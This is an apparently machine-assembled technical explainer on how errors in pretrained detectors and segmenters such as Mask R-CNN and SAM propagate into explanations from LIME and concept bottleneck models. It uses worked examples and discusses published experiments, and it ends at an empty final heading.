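# Auditing pretrained detectors and segmenters inside explainable vision systems, and checking their explanations with people

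## How a detector or segmenter becomes part of an explanation

An explainable vision system classifies or describes images and also gives reasons that a person can inspect, such as a highlighted region, a list of named properties or a short statement about the objects in view. Its developers seldom train every part themselves. Many take a detector or segmenter that another group has trained, leave it unchanged, and build the explanation from its output. A detector draws boxes around objects and gives each box a confidence score and usually a name. A segmenter marks the exact pixels that belong to an object or region, and this set of pixels is called a mask. Some segmenters are promptable, meaning they return masks for whatever a user indicates. The original Segment Anything Model (SAM) worked from points and boxes and had no vocabulary, while the later SAM 3 also accepts phrases, as *Promptable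 Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026) explains.

When a pretrained model is part of a larger system, its mistakes become mistakes in the explanation. If the model misses a dog, the explanation omits the dog without warning the reader. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025), which presents a classifier built on a pretrained model that finds objects, therefore calls for "careful auditing and user-in-the-loop validation". Auditing means measuring the pretrained model's errors and tracing them into the explanation. In user-in-the-loop validation, users check the system's explanations, and somebody records and measures those checks.

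### Boxes, masks and scores

Given a photograph of two dogs on a lawn with a grey wheeled bin behind them, a detector might return three boxes: "dog" with a confidence of 0.92, "dog" with 0.45, and "car" with 0.30, drawn around the bin. The developer sets a confidence threshold and discards every box below it. Some systems instead use object proposals, which are unclassified regions that may contain an object.

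To check a detector, an auditor needs boxes drawn by people and a rule for what counts as a match. The usual rule uses intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two regions divided by their combined area. Suppose the human box around the second dog measures 100 by 100 pixels, and the detector's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, which gives an IoU of 0.67. A shift of 40 pixels would give 6,000 over 14,000, or 0.43. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) describes a convention in which a detection is correct if it has the right class and an IoU above 0.5, and each real object can match only one detection. Under this convention, the box can be 20 pixels off and still pass, but not 40. The formula is the same for masks, with mask pixels in place of box areas.

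Precision is the share of the detector's outputs that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that it finds. A threshold of 0.25 keeps all three boxes, so precision is two thirds and recall is 1. Raising the threshold to 0.40 removes the false car, and both measures are then 1. Raising it to 0.50 also removes the second dog, so recall falls to one half while precision stays at 1. One threshold may get everything right in a single photograph, but over thousands of photographs, a higher threshold generally increases precision and lowers recall.

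Benchmarks summarise this trade-off as mean average precision, which is the area under the curve of precision against recall, averaged over all classes. Bolya and colleagues object that this number doesn't show which mistakes a detector makes. They note that for a tumour detector, finding the tumour arguably matters more than locating its edge exactly, whereas a robot hand may fumble if the box is slightly off. Their toolbox sorts errors into six types by class and IoU. *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection* (Adeniji et al., 2026) applies it to blood-smear images with the same cut-offs. The mistakes that matter most for explanations are missed objects, invented objects (detections with an IoU below 0.1 with every real object), wrong boundaries (right class, IoU between 0.1 and 0.5) and wrong names. If an explanation counts dogs, a duplicate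 box on the same dog has the same effect as an invented object.

### How LIME and concept bottleneck models explain

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a single prediction of a trained classifier without looking inside it. A segmentation algorithm first divides the image into regions. LIME then makes many copies of the image with randomly chosen regions greyed out, runs the classifier on each copy, and records the probability of the predicted class. It weights each copy by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off, so copies with less hidden count for more. Finally, it fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which regions are visible, using only a few of them. The model's coefficients are the explanation. A large positive coefficient means that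 the region pushed the classifier towards its answer. Ribeiro and colleagues note that this method cannot explain why a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because no combination of present and absent regions can express the reason.

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has its explanation built into its two stages. The first stage turns the image into scores for named concepts, and the second predicts the label from those scores alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built one model that scored ten clinical variables, such as bone spurs, before grading knee arthritis, and another that scored 112 bird attributes, such as wing colour, before choosing among 200 species. The bird model's second stage is a single linear layer, so each concept contributes its score multiplied by a weight. People can also intervene on the concepts. A radiologist who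 sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct that value, and the model predicts again. Koh and colleagues would not expect interventions to give meaningful results where the predicted concepts do not match the true ones.

### Three jobs for a pretrained component

A pretrained detector or segmenter can find objects while the system runs, draw the regions that an explanation method scores for importance, or label the training images from which a new model learns its concepts. The same mistake has different consequences in each use.

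When the detector finds objects at run time, later stages depend on its boxes. If it misses an object, the explanation leaves out that object's concepts, and rules that require the object to be absent can apply wrongly. For example, the rule "a cow and no person" applies when the detector overlooks the farmer. If the detector reports an object that isn't in the scene, it adds a false reason to the explanation and blocks any rule that requires that object to be absent. A wrong boundary changes what the box contains. If the system crops the box and scores the crop for concepts, it may list "bumper" as one of a dog's properties because the box around the dog was too wide.

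A detector can give a real object the wrong name, and the definition of the category may be as much at fault as the detector. *DASH* (2025) used a detector called OWLv2 to check whether named objects were present in photographs, and found that it did not count trucks or vans as cars. If the only vehicle in a photograph is a delivery van, whether "no car" is correct depends on what the reader means by a car. A manual check also found that most of the detector's errors came from a few object categories. The detector failed on some pots and taps in plain view, and on plush mice and coloured eggs. An average over all categories would have made the risk of error look small and evenly spread.

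In LIME, the segmenter divides the image into regions, and only whole regions can receive credit. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) explains this dependence step by step. LIME's default segmenters use graph or clustering methods that were not designed to distinguish objects, so Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) replaced them with SAM in *Beyond Pixels*. The segmenter's most harmful mistake is probably a wrong boundary. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, stood in front of snow. When the classifier mislabeled a husky as a wolf, LIME highlighted the snow. If the segmenter had put the snow and the animal in one region, the highlight would have covered both, and a viewer could have concluded that the classifier was relying on the dog's appearance.

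A missed object is the extreme case of this. It has no region of its own, so its credit goes to the background around it. An invented object, such as a shadow given its own region, splits the credit into more pieces. Knab and colleagues warn that LIME becomes unstable on images with many segments and can give two contradictory explanations of the same image. A wrong name doesn't affect the calculation, because LIME's regions have no names until a viewer looks at the highlighted patch and supplies one.

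A detector can affect an explanation long before anyone sees it, by labelling the data a classifier learns from. Expert concept labels are expensive, so *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) had a language model list visible features for each class and passed the phrases to Grounding DINO, a detector that takes text. An image counts as showing a concept if at least one box for it clears the confidence threshold. The new classifier learns from these labels, so when the detector misses an object, the training data wrongly marks the concept as absent. Scattered misses only make the learned concept less precise, but if the detector regularly overlooks small red bills, the classifier may learn to apply "red bill" only to large ones. If the detector never finds a concept, the method deletes it from the vocabulary, and no later explanation can mention it.

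A detector that invents objects broadens the concept the classifier learns, because it labels the concept "present" in images that lack it. A wrong name produces a false "present" for one concept and a false "absent" for another. Misplaced boxes also matter, because Srivastava and colleagues crop training images to randomly chosen boxes and train the classifier to name the concept in the crop, so a misplaced box attaches the name to the wrong pixels. Box position would hardly matter if the labels recorded only presence. Users can't notice these errors at run time, because there is no detector box to inspect. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, find machine-supplied concept labels less reliable than expert ones. In their experiments, expert labels for as little as 1% of the images gave more accurate concepts than machine labels alone.

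### Two dogs, no car

Most explanations combine several outputs of the component, so the chances of error accumulate. Suppose a scene contains two dogs and no car, and the component detects each dog with probability 0.9 and falsely detects a car with probability 0.05. If these events are independent, the explanation "two dogs, no car" is produced in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 77% of such scenes. Nearly a quarter of the explanations are therefore wrong, even though the component is right at least 90% of the time on each object. With five dogs and no car, only 56% of the explanations are correct. This calculation ignores false dog detections, which usually make the count wrong but occasionally correct it, as when the component misses one dog and mistakes a cushion for another.

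Assuming that errors are independent is generous to the component, though the average is not where the assumption helps it most. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) argues that occlusion, distance and poor image quality make an object harder both to name and to locate. Similarly, darkness that hides one dog will tend to hide the other. When errors cluster in this way, more scenes are free of error, so the average rises. With the rates given, it must lie between 75%, when no two errors fall in the same scene, and 90%, when errors coincide as often as they can.

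An average can hide errors that are concentrated in certain scenes. Suppose one photograph in five is dark, and the component finds each dog with probability 0.6 in dark photographs and 0.975 in bright ones. The average is still 0.9. If the errors are independent within each kind of scene, the statement is right in 79% of all scenes, slightly more than before, but in 90% of the bright ones and only 34% of the dark ones. A difference like this in a component's error rate, between kinds of image or between groups of people, is called a subgroup gap.

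Assuming that errors are independent over time makes a detector look more reliable than it is. If misses were independent from one video frame to the next, a second frame would cut the chance of overlooking a dog from 10% to 1%. Standard tracking software makes this assumption, but *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) calls it unrealistic because detections at nearby moments are highly correlated. If a bush hides the dog in both frames, the second frame adds almost nothing. Detecting one object can also make a system miss another. To remove duplicates, many systems drop any box that overlaps too much with a more confident one; *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* sets the limit at an IoU of 0.5. This filter can discard the box around a second dog standing close behind the first, which moves the figure towards the 75% end.

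### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can describe an image correctly without showing what the classifier used. "Two dogs, no car" may be true of a photograph even if the dogs had no effect on the prediction. Faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects what the model actually used, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. Both are separate from whether the explanation is true of the image. If the detector or segmenter reports a car that isn't there and the classifier relies on it, an explanation that cites the car is false about the image but faithful to the classifier, and a person trying to find the fault would want that explanation.

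The argument in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is about language models but also applies to images. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither people's ratings of an explanation nor their success in using it can establish faithfulness. They also want claims that a model is interpretable by design to be checked, and faithfulness to be measured by degrees, since hardly any explanation would be completely faithful.

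Researchers measure faithfulness and plausibility in different ways. One test of faithfulness removes the parts of the input that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the prediction changes. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) tested image classifiers that explain their predictions by pointing to object parts. When the classifiers had to encode the explained regions in isolation, they lost most of their accuracy, so they must have used information from outside those regions. Measuring plausibility requires a human standard, so *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) compares a heatmap with the areas of the lung where a radiologist would expect signs of pneumonia. A heatmap could match those areas even if the classifier had used a mark at the edge of the film.

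An explanation that is plausible but not faithful can do harm. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), AI models that graded answers about images rejected 73.0% of the wrong answers when shown no explanation and 57.5% when shown a plain one. The judges were models, so the size of the effect may be different for people.

### Three levels of checking

An auditor can check the component alone, the component in its pipeline, or the explanation with its users. Checks on the component alone compare its boxes, masks or labels with human ones. A component that scores well on these checks may do worse in a pipeline, where the images and phrases may differ from those of the benchmark. Errors also matter differently in a pipeline than on a benchmark. A detector that is excellent on average but poor on cars will undermine every explanation that contains "no car", and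 a box with an IoU of 0.6 counts as correct on the benchmark even when it includes part of a neighbouring object.

Testing a component within its pipeline shows how its errors affect the explanation. One way to do this is to swap the component for another and compare the results. The accuracy of the final label is a poor substitute for such tests. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested three classifiers that used machine-supplied concepts to tell male from female celebrities. The classifiers scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on the label (F1, which combines precision and recall). They scored between 0.32 and 0.41 on the concepts, measured by how well the concept scores ranked images with a concept above images without it. A model with human concept labels reached 0.75 on the same measure.

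Leakage can let a classifier get labels right with bad concepts. The concept scores carry extra information about the label, and the last stage uses that information instead of the concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that leakage undermines interventions as well as interpretation. Suppose a network describes each image by d numbers, and k "concepts" are random mixtures of those numbers. Srivastava and colleagues proved that a linear classifier given only these concepts can approximate any linear classifier given the original numbers, with an expected squared error of at most λ(1 − k/d)‖w‖², where w holds the weights of the classifier being approximated and λ measures how widely the numbers vary. The error is zero when k = d, so with enough concepts, a classifier can be highly accurate even if the concepts mean nothing.

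Even when an explanation is true and faithful, users may misread it, ignore it, or assume the system's answer is right just because it comes with an explanation. That assumption leads to over-reliance, measured as the share of the system's wrong answers that people accept. Only tests with people reveal these failures, and such tests are rare. *Keeping Parts Honest* cites a count in which fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI include one. In its own pilot, 33 participants predicted the model's decisions correctly most often with the explanations designed to be faithful.

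In an early example, the wolf and husky experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue; afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. All the students saw the same images twice and there was no comparison group, so some of the change may come from the second look. The fault was also unusually easy to find, and the classifier had been built to have it. Good results with users also don't show that the levels below are sound. Jacovi and Goldberg describe hypothetical users who did well with highlights of randomly chosen words.

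## Swapping the object finder in an object-based classifier

*Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* tests its classifier, OCB, with two pretrained object finders: Mask R-CNN, a detector that learned a fixed list of everyday categories, and SAM, which has no vocabulary. OCB describes each object in words and predicts a label from those words. Swapping the object finder changed the results by less than 1.5 points on four of five datasets. On the fifth, the difference was 6.4 points, but the object finder was not the only thing that changed.

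### From proposals to a label

The object finder returns boxes, each with a certainty score. OCB makes no use of category names, even where the finder supplies them, so at this stage a box is only a proposal. A filter keeps the set

B_r = {b : t_min ≤ size(b) ≤ t_max, s(b) ≥ t_cer, and IoU(b, b′) ≤ t_IoU for every kept box b′ of higher certainty}, with |B_r| ≤ k,

where size(b) is the box's share of the image area and s(b) is its certainty. The algorithm discards boxes that are too small, too large or too uncertain. It sorts the rest by certainty, drops any box that overlaps too much with a better one, and keeps the first k.

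Each threshold trades one kind of error for another, so an auditor should vary them all. The minimum size was 1% of the image for Mask R-CNN and 2% for SAM. In a 640 by 480 pixel photograph, those are squares about 55 and 78 pixels wide, and a cup on a distant table could be smaller than either. The maximum size, 85%, removes boxes that cover nearly the whole image. The certainty thresholds, 0.2 for Mask R-CNN and 0.94 for SAM, are on different scales. Mask R-CNN's score measures confidence that the box holds an object of a known category. SAM's score measures how little a mask changes when the cut-off for including pixels moves, so a shadow with a crisp edge can score well.

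The overlap limit, an IoU of 0.5, cannot remove every box around a part of an object. When one box lies inside another, their IoU is the smaller area divided by the larger. If a box around an aeroplane's tail covers a third of the aeroplane's own box, their IoU is 0.33, so the filter keeps both. The paper's appendix shows an aeroplane with several remaining boxes as a typical failure. Finally, k limits the number of proposals by keeping the most certain ones, but certainty may have little to do with an object's relevance to the task.

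OCB crops and resizes the remaining boxes, then passes the crops and the whole image to a method called SpLiCE. SpLiCE uses CLIP, a model that encodes images and text in the same numerical space. SpLiCE approximates an image's CLIP encoding as a weighted sum of the encodings of vocabulary words, and the weights serve as concept scores. A penalty keeps most weights at zero.

The next step combines the scores from the whole image and up to k crops. Concatenation keeps every score separate, so a vocabulary of C words produces (k + 1)C numbers. Three other options keep one number per word, which is the sum over all views, the maximum, or the count of views with a nonzero score. A fifth option keeps both the sum and the count. The count is easy to misread because it includes the whole image, so a single pelican that SpLiCE detects in both the full photo and its crop has a count of two. A linear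 layer, the only part trained for OCB, then predicts the label from the combined scores.

### One false proposal

The same paper introduces COCOLogic, a dataset in which a single box can determine an image's class. Its photographs come from COCO, a large collection in which people have outlined and named everyday objects, and are sorted into ten classes by logical rules. "Empty Seat" requires a couch or chair and no person, while "Occupied Interior" requires the same furniture and at least one person.

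Suppose a photograph shows an empty chair beside a coat on a hook. The detector proposes the chair with certainty 0.9 and the coat with 0.25, both above the threshold of 0.2. SpLiCE gives the whole image a "person" score of 0 but gives the coat's crop 0.3. Suppose also that the linear layer outputs "Occupied Interior" whenever 5 × person − 1 is positive, where person is the sum of the "person" scores. Without the coat's box, the result is −1 and the label is "Empty Seat", with the explanation that there is a chair and no person. With the box, the result is 5 × 0.3 − 1 = 0.5 and the label becomes "Occupied Interior", with the explanation that there is a chair and a person.

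The label and the explanation are now both wrong, but they agree, so a reader sees no inconsistency. The explanation is still faithful, because the classifier did rely on "person". Raising the certainty threshold to 0.3 or setting k to 1 would correct both the label and the explanation. Counting would make this kind of error worse if the layer's weights stayed the same, because it turns a weak score of 0.3 into a full 1.

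### Mask R-CNN against SAM

The table gives the results in per cent. For PASCAL VOC and COCO, where an image can have several labels, the measure is mean average precision. For SUN397, a collection of scenes such as snow fields and deserts, it is accuracy. For COCOLogic it is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on its ten classes. The "equal capacity" column gives results for a baseline that scores only the whole image, but with a weaker penalty, so that it has about as many active concepts as OCB. This controls for the possibility that OCB does better only because several crops produce more active concepts than one image.

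| Dataset | No objects | No objects, equal capacity | OCB with SAM | OCB with Mask R-CNN | Mask R-CNN, 2% minimum size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 82.42 | 82.90 | 84.37 | 85.75 | 85.21 |
| COCO, broad categories | 84.73 | 86.31 | 86.91 | 87.33 | 86.93 |
| COCO, fine categories | 59.19 | 61.70 | 63.33 | 64.12 | 63.45 |
| SUN397 | 74.79 | 74.85 | 75.13 | 75.28 | 75.35 |
| COCOLogic | 58.84 | 60.01 | 62.42 | 68.84 | 66.20 |

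The classifier beats both baselines in every comparison, with either object finder. On COCOLogic, it gains 8.8 points over the equal-capacity baseline with Mask R-CNN but only 2.4 with SAM, so replacing Mask R-CNN with SAM removes almost three quarters of the gain.

The last column comes from a separate experiment in the appendix. In the main results, Mask R-CNN had a lower minimum size than SAM. With SAM's limit of 2%, its lead on COCOLogic shrinks from 6.4 points to 3.8, and its lead on COCO's broad categories nearly disappears. Some of Mask R-CNN's apparent advantage may therefore come from the size filter rather than the model. How SAM would do with a limit of 1% is unknown.

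The aggregation method and k matter at least as much as the choice of object finder. In the appendix, Mask R-CNN's COCOLogic results for thirty combinations of the two settings range from 59.82 to 68.84, a wider spread than the gap between Mask R-CNN and SAM. The main comparison uses the highest of the thirty results, and ten of them fall below SAM's 62.42. The paper has no such breakdown for SAM, so readers cannot tell whether the ranking would hold across settings.

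The small standard deviations, about 0.1 on COCOLogic, come from five training runs of the linear layer, so they do not measure how the score would change with other test photographs. That could matter because "Animal Meets Traffic" has 24 images and "Occupied Interior" has 8,252, yet each class contributes a tenth of the balanced accuracy. Even if all 24 were test images, misclassifying one more of them would lower the total by 0.4 points.

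### What Mask R-CNN had already learned

A larger problem is that Mask R-CNN was trained on COCO's categories, and COCOLogic's labels are rules over COCO's annotations. The detector has therefore been trained to find the objects that decide the label, such as people, chairs, dogs and cars, and to ignore objects outside the list. SAM has not, so it may propose a cushion, a window or a shirt, and these take up places among the k proposals. Because the swap compares a detector trained on the test's own categories with a general-purpose segmenter, its result may not carry over to a task about surgical instruments or bird parts.

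The other datasets do little to separate the two explanations. All of PASCAL VOC's categories are also in COCO. Only SUN397 lies mostly outside Mask R-CNN's training, and there the two finders differ by 0.15 points. This small gap would be expected if Mask R-CNN's advantage came from familiar categories, but scene classification depends so little on objects that almost any two finders might perform about equally. A fairer test would use similar rules about objects outside COCO's categories.

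The test images may also overlap with Mask R-CNN's training images. The paper lists 24,493 images for COCOLogic, but the validation split of COCO's 2017 release has only 5,000. If COCOLogic uses that release, at least about four fifths of its images must come from the training split, which is usually used to train public Mask R-CNN models. The paper does not state which split supplied the test images. If they came from the training split, Mask R-CNN had already been trained on those photographs and their correct boxes. The dataset's successor, *COCOLogic-V2* (Steinmann, Wüst and colleagues, 2026), takes its test images from the validation split, and its dataset card specifies the 2017 release. This removes the overlap in images but leaves the overlap in categories.

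### More proposals and smaller crops

With maximum aggregation on COCO, precision on the fine categories rises steadily from 60.90 with one proposal to 64.12 with ten. With sum aggregation on COCOLogic, balanced accuracy is 67.77 with one proposal, peaks at 68.84 with three, and falls to 65.40 with ten. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* attributes the decline to faulty and redundant detections, which are especially harmful when a rule counts objects or requires one to be absent. The coat in the example above is an error of this kind. A setting that suits a task about presence can therefore be wrong for a task about absence, even with the same detector and photographs.

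Reducing the minimum box size from 1% to 0.5% of the image raised the score on four of the five datasets, including COCOLogic, where it went from 68.76 to 69.31. But the paper also reports that small crops sometimes produce noisy concepts, because SpLiCE works better on full images. In its illustration of a dinner table, the words for the crops include "patent" and "rhinestone". Because accuracy doesn't measure the quality of explanations, a developer who chooses the threshold by accuracy alone could end up with a better classifier and worse explanations without noticing.

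Aggregation affects the explanation too. When OCB sums the crops' scores or takes their maximum, the combined vector no longer shows which object a concept came from. If two crops both contribute to "person", the user sees one number. Concatenation keeps the connection, but with three proposals on COCOLogic it reaches only 66.32, compared with 68.84 for the sum. The project page for *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* describes concepts as traceable to their objects. This is true even for the sum and the maximum if the system stores every crop's scores. For the sum, the layer multiplies the total by a weight, which is the same as weighting each crop's score and adding the results, so each crop's share of the prediction can be calculated exactly. For the maximum, the crop with the highest score supplies the whole value.

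Nobody has yet tested whether people benefit from these object-level explanations. The paper's latest version, from October 2025, has no human study, and its checklist marks the questions about human participants as not applicable. The only evidence that the explanations are more informative is two illustrated photographs. The impact statement calls for auditing and warns that biases in CLIP or SAM could make explanations misleading or culturally insensitive, but the paper does not measure how often the proposals are correct.

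It also lacks a control with random boxes. A box placed anywhere gives CLIP a closer view of part of the scene, which might account for some of OCB's gain. The nearest comparison is with a CBM that scores patches of the image instead of objects. With a shared vocabulary and no sparsity penalty, the patch-based CBM scored 65.81 on COCOLogic and OCB scored 68.63. This suggests finding objects helps, but the two systems differ in more than the location of their crops.

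### Removing segments, with random controls

*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues, 2025) includes random controls, but in a test that removes regions instead of replacing the model that finds them. Its classifier, SEG-MIL-CBM, uses CLIP to choose likely concepts for an image, Grounding DINO to draw boxes for them, and SAM to turn the boxes into masks. Each segment i gets a score g_{i,y} and an attention weight α_{i,y} for class y, and the class total is Σ α_{i,y} g_{i,y}. The explanation ranks segments by their positive contributions to this sum, leaving out a class constant that isn't tied to any region.

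A segment's contribution to a sum is arithmetically faithful, but removing the segment also changes the attention on all the others. Eisenberg and colleagues therefore set the encodings of the top-ranked segments to zero and ran the model again, recomputing the attention. They also started with every segment's encoding at zero and restored the top-ranked ones. They did both for 3,000 test photographs of birds and compared their ranking with several others.

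Restoring only the top-ranked segment preserved the original prediction in 90.5% of the images, compared with 68.2% for a random segment and 83.3% for a random segment matched for area. About two thirds of the advantage over a random segment therefore comes from picking large segments, and about seven percentage points are due to the ranking itself. Deleting the top five segments changed 22.2% of predictions, compared with 6.9% for random segments and 15.7% for random segments of the same area.

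Two further controls ranked segments by size alone and by CLIP's own scores. Removing the top-ranked segment left 84.8% of predictions unchanged with the size ranking and 84.9% with the CLIP ranking. The explanation therefore contains information about the classifier that neither size nor CLIP provides. The effect is still modest, since almost four in five predictions stay the same after removing the five segments that the explanation ranks as most important. This may be because segments overlap or are redundant.

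The controls support the choice of regions but do not test the concept names. When Eisenberg and colleagues ranked segments by attention alone, without the concept scores, the results were almost identical, again 90.5% and 22.2%. They checked the names separately against human annotations of the birds' attributes. Their ranking had a mean average precision of 18.4%, compared with 17.1% for names attached by attention alone and 11.2% for random attributes. However, the attention-based names were more often right among the top five.

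### Adding the true objects to the comparison

Removing segments can only test the segments that the pipeline produced. If SAM never outlines the bird's beak, no deletion will show that the beak is missing. Swapping a component shows how sensitive the result is to that choice, but it can also miss omissions, because both components may overlook the same object. Eisenberg and colleagues also list published results for DCBM, another CBM built on image regions, with three different region finders. With a ResNet-50 encoder, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, was 58.7% with all three, though they may not have found the same regions, or the right ones. On the bird photographs, accuracy ranged from 59.0% to 64.6% across the three finders, but only from 74.1% to 76.7% with a stronger encoder. Sensitivity to the component thus depends on the task and the rest of the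 pipeline.

OCB predicts labels from the whole image as well as from the object crops. On PASCAL VOC, the crops alone scored 77.48, the whole image alone 82.42, and both together 85.75. If the finder misses a chair, the whole-image scores may still include "chair", and the predicted label may not change. Comparing final accuracy will then understate the finder's errors. To learn how the explanation changes, an auditor would have to record which concepts and counts differ after the swap. The OCB experiments did not report these differences.

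*COCOLogic-V2* supplies the missing reference by including the true objects as one of the options. It has ten yes-or-no rules, such as "exactly two of bottle, cup and pizza". It also picks out near-boundary images, which fail a rule by a single change, such as a photograph with all three items or with only a bottle. Steinmann and colleagues added these images partly because the first COCOLogic allowed shortcuts, such as predicting the class for bowls with animals from a bowl alone.

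With the true object labels and a small neural network as the last stage, balanced accuracy was 99.6% and accuracy on near-boundary images was 94.3%. When Mask R-CNN's detections replaced the true labels, balanced accuracy was still 92.1%, but near-boundary accuracy fell to 48.5%, about the level of guessing. These conditions favour the detector, since the rules use the categories it was trained to find. OCB, also with a small network, had a balanced accuracy of 86.2% and a near-boundary accuracy of 31.3%. The detector-based models and OCB had access to object counts but did little better than the other models on counting rules. Steinmann and colleagues attribute this to noise in the concepts.

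The linear layer that makes OCB easy to read can hide this damage. With a linear last stage, even the true labels gave only 44.1% on near-boundary images, because a weighted sum cannot express rules such as "exactly three cups", and Mask R-CNN's detections gave 42.0%. That difference is about two points, compared with 46 points for a last stage able to use correct objects. An auditor who had run only the linear version could have concluded that the detector's errors hardly matter.

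## Changing the image segments that LIME scores

Replacing the segmenter that LIME uses can change the explanation but not the predictions, because LIME explains a classifier that already exists. Replacing the object finder in OCB changes the classifier itself, so the label and the explanation can change together.

### From segments to coefficients

Ribeiro and colleagues left the choice of segmenter open and accepted superpixels from "any standard algorithm". A superpixel is a patch of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, give the default settings for each of LIME's steps:

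1. An algorithm called quickshift divides the image into d superpixels, typically several dozen.
2. In each of 1,000 copies, LIME hides every superpixel with probability one half, by painting it in its own average colour.
3. The classifier scores each copy i, which gives a probability y_i for the class in question.
4. Each copy receives a weight π_i = exp(−D_i²/2ν²), where D_i is 1 minus the square root of the share of superpixels still visible, and ν is 0.25.
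5. After fitting the linear model, LIME highlights the superpixels with the largest positive coefficients, usually five.

The fit chooses the coefficients β that minimise

Σ_i π_i (y_i − β_0 − Σ_j β_j z_ij)² + λ‖β‖²,

where z_ij is 1 if superpixel j is visible in copy i and 0 if it is hidden. The squared term is the linear model's error on one copy. The last term discourages large coefficients, but with λ = 1 and 1,000 copies it has little effect.

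The segmenter determines how many coefficients LIME fits and which pixels each one covers. It also influences the weight of each copy of the image, which depends on how many superpixels are hidden and not on their area. If a sliver of sky and the dog are one superpixel each, a copy missing only the sky has the same weight as one missing only the dog. A copy with half its superpixels hidden has a weight of 0.50, and one with three quarters hidden has 0.14.

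The segmenter also affects the colour LIME uses to hide each superpixel, because that colour is the superpixel's own average. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that an important superpixel can have a coefficient near zero if its replacement looks like the original. For example, a patch of snow filled with its average colour is still white, so the output of a classifier that relies on snow may hardly change.

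### Merging and splitting the evidence

Suppose a photograph contains a bird, some water and some reeds, and a classifier's probability for "duck" is

0.3 + 0.4 × water + 0.2 × bird − 0.3 × reeds,

where each name stands for 1 if that part is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The whole photograph scores 0.6. With one segment for each part, LIME recovers the three coefficients almost exactly. The explanation is that the water counts most, the bird helps, and the reeds count against "duck".

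If the segmenter merges the water with the reeds, they appear and disappear together. Their joint coefficient is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, so the bird ranks first with 0.2. If the segmenter merges the bird with the water instead, their joint coefficient is 0.6, and the viewer sees both highlighted as a single region. The classifier is the same in all three cases. Making more copies would not separate the effects of the merged parts, because no copy shows one without the other.

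Garreau and Mardaoui proved a general version of this for classifiers that compute a weighted sum of pixel values. For these classifiers, a segment's coefficient is the sum, over the segment's pixels, of each pixel's weight times the difference between the pixel's value and its replacement value. If the replacement colour is fixed, a merged segment's coefficient is the sum of the two original coefficients.

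They also studied a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright, and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies inside one segment and hidden segments turn black, that segment's coefficient is 1. If boundaries cut the shape into p pieces, each piece's segment has a coefficient of about 1/2^(p−1). This is because, when all copies have similar weights, a segment's coefficient is twice the difference between the average score with that segment visible and the average score over all copies. For a shape in two pieces, these averages are 1/2 and 1/4, so each segment's coefficient is 0.5. For four pieces, it is 0.125.

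Segments that contain part of the shape receive equal credit, however small the part. If a slightly misplaced boundary leaves one pixel of the shape in the background segment, the background receives as much credit as the segment containing the rest of the shape.

### Identification codes on scanned documents

*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* describes a real case of merged evidence. Its classifier sorts scanned pages into types such as invoices and forms. Earlier research had found that classifiers trained on the same document collection often rely on identification codes printed on the pages. The experiment compared SLIC, a classical algorithm that groups pixels by colour and position, with a pretrained text detector that draws a box around each piece of text.

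Using the text boxes as segments, LIME ranked the code first in 15 of 60 documents. With SLIC, the code reached the top five in only 5 of those 15. In the other ten, its average rank was about 39, so an analyst would not have noticed it. The code is small, and SLIC tends to merge it with the blank paper around it. However, the comparison covers only documents where the text boxes had succeeded, so it doesn't count codes that only SLIC found.

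The same experiment measured faithfulness with a deletion test and an insertion test. The deletion test hides segments from most to least important and takes the area under the classifier's confidence curve, so lower is better. The insertion test starts from a fully masked page and restores segments in the same order, so higher is better. The text boxes scored 0.764 on insertion and 0.031 on deletion, compared with 0.374 and 0.089 for SLIC.

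These scores depend heavily on which parts of the page the method can hide. Adding the rest of the page as one more segment lowered insertion to 0.179 and raised deletion to 0.359, perhaps because the text boxes alone had left the background untouched. Stability is also a poor guide to whether segments are meaningful, because sixteen coefficients are easier to estimate than a hundred, whatever the segments contain. A plain grid of sixteen rectangles, which ignores the page's contents, gave the most repeatable rankings, with an average correlation of 0.975 between runs, compared with 0.933 for the text boxes and 0.792 for SLIC.

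### SAM in place of superpixels

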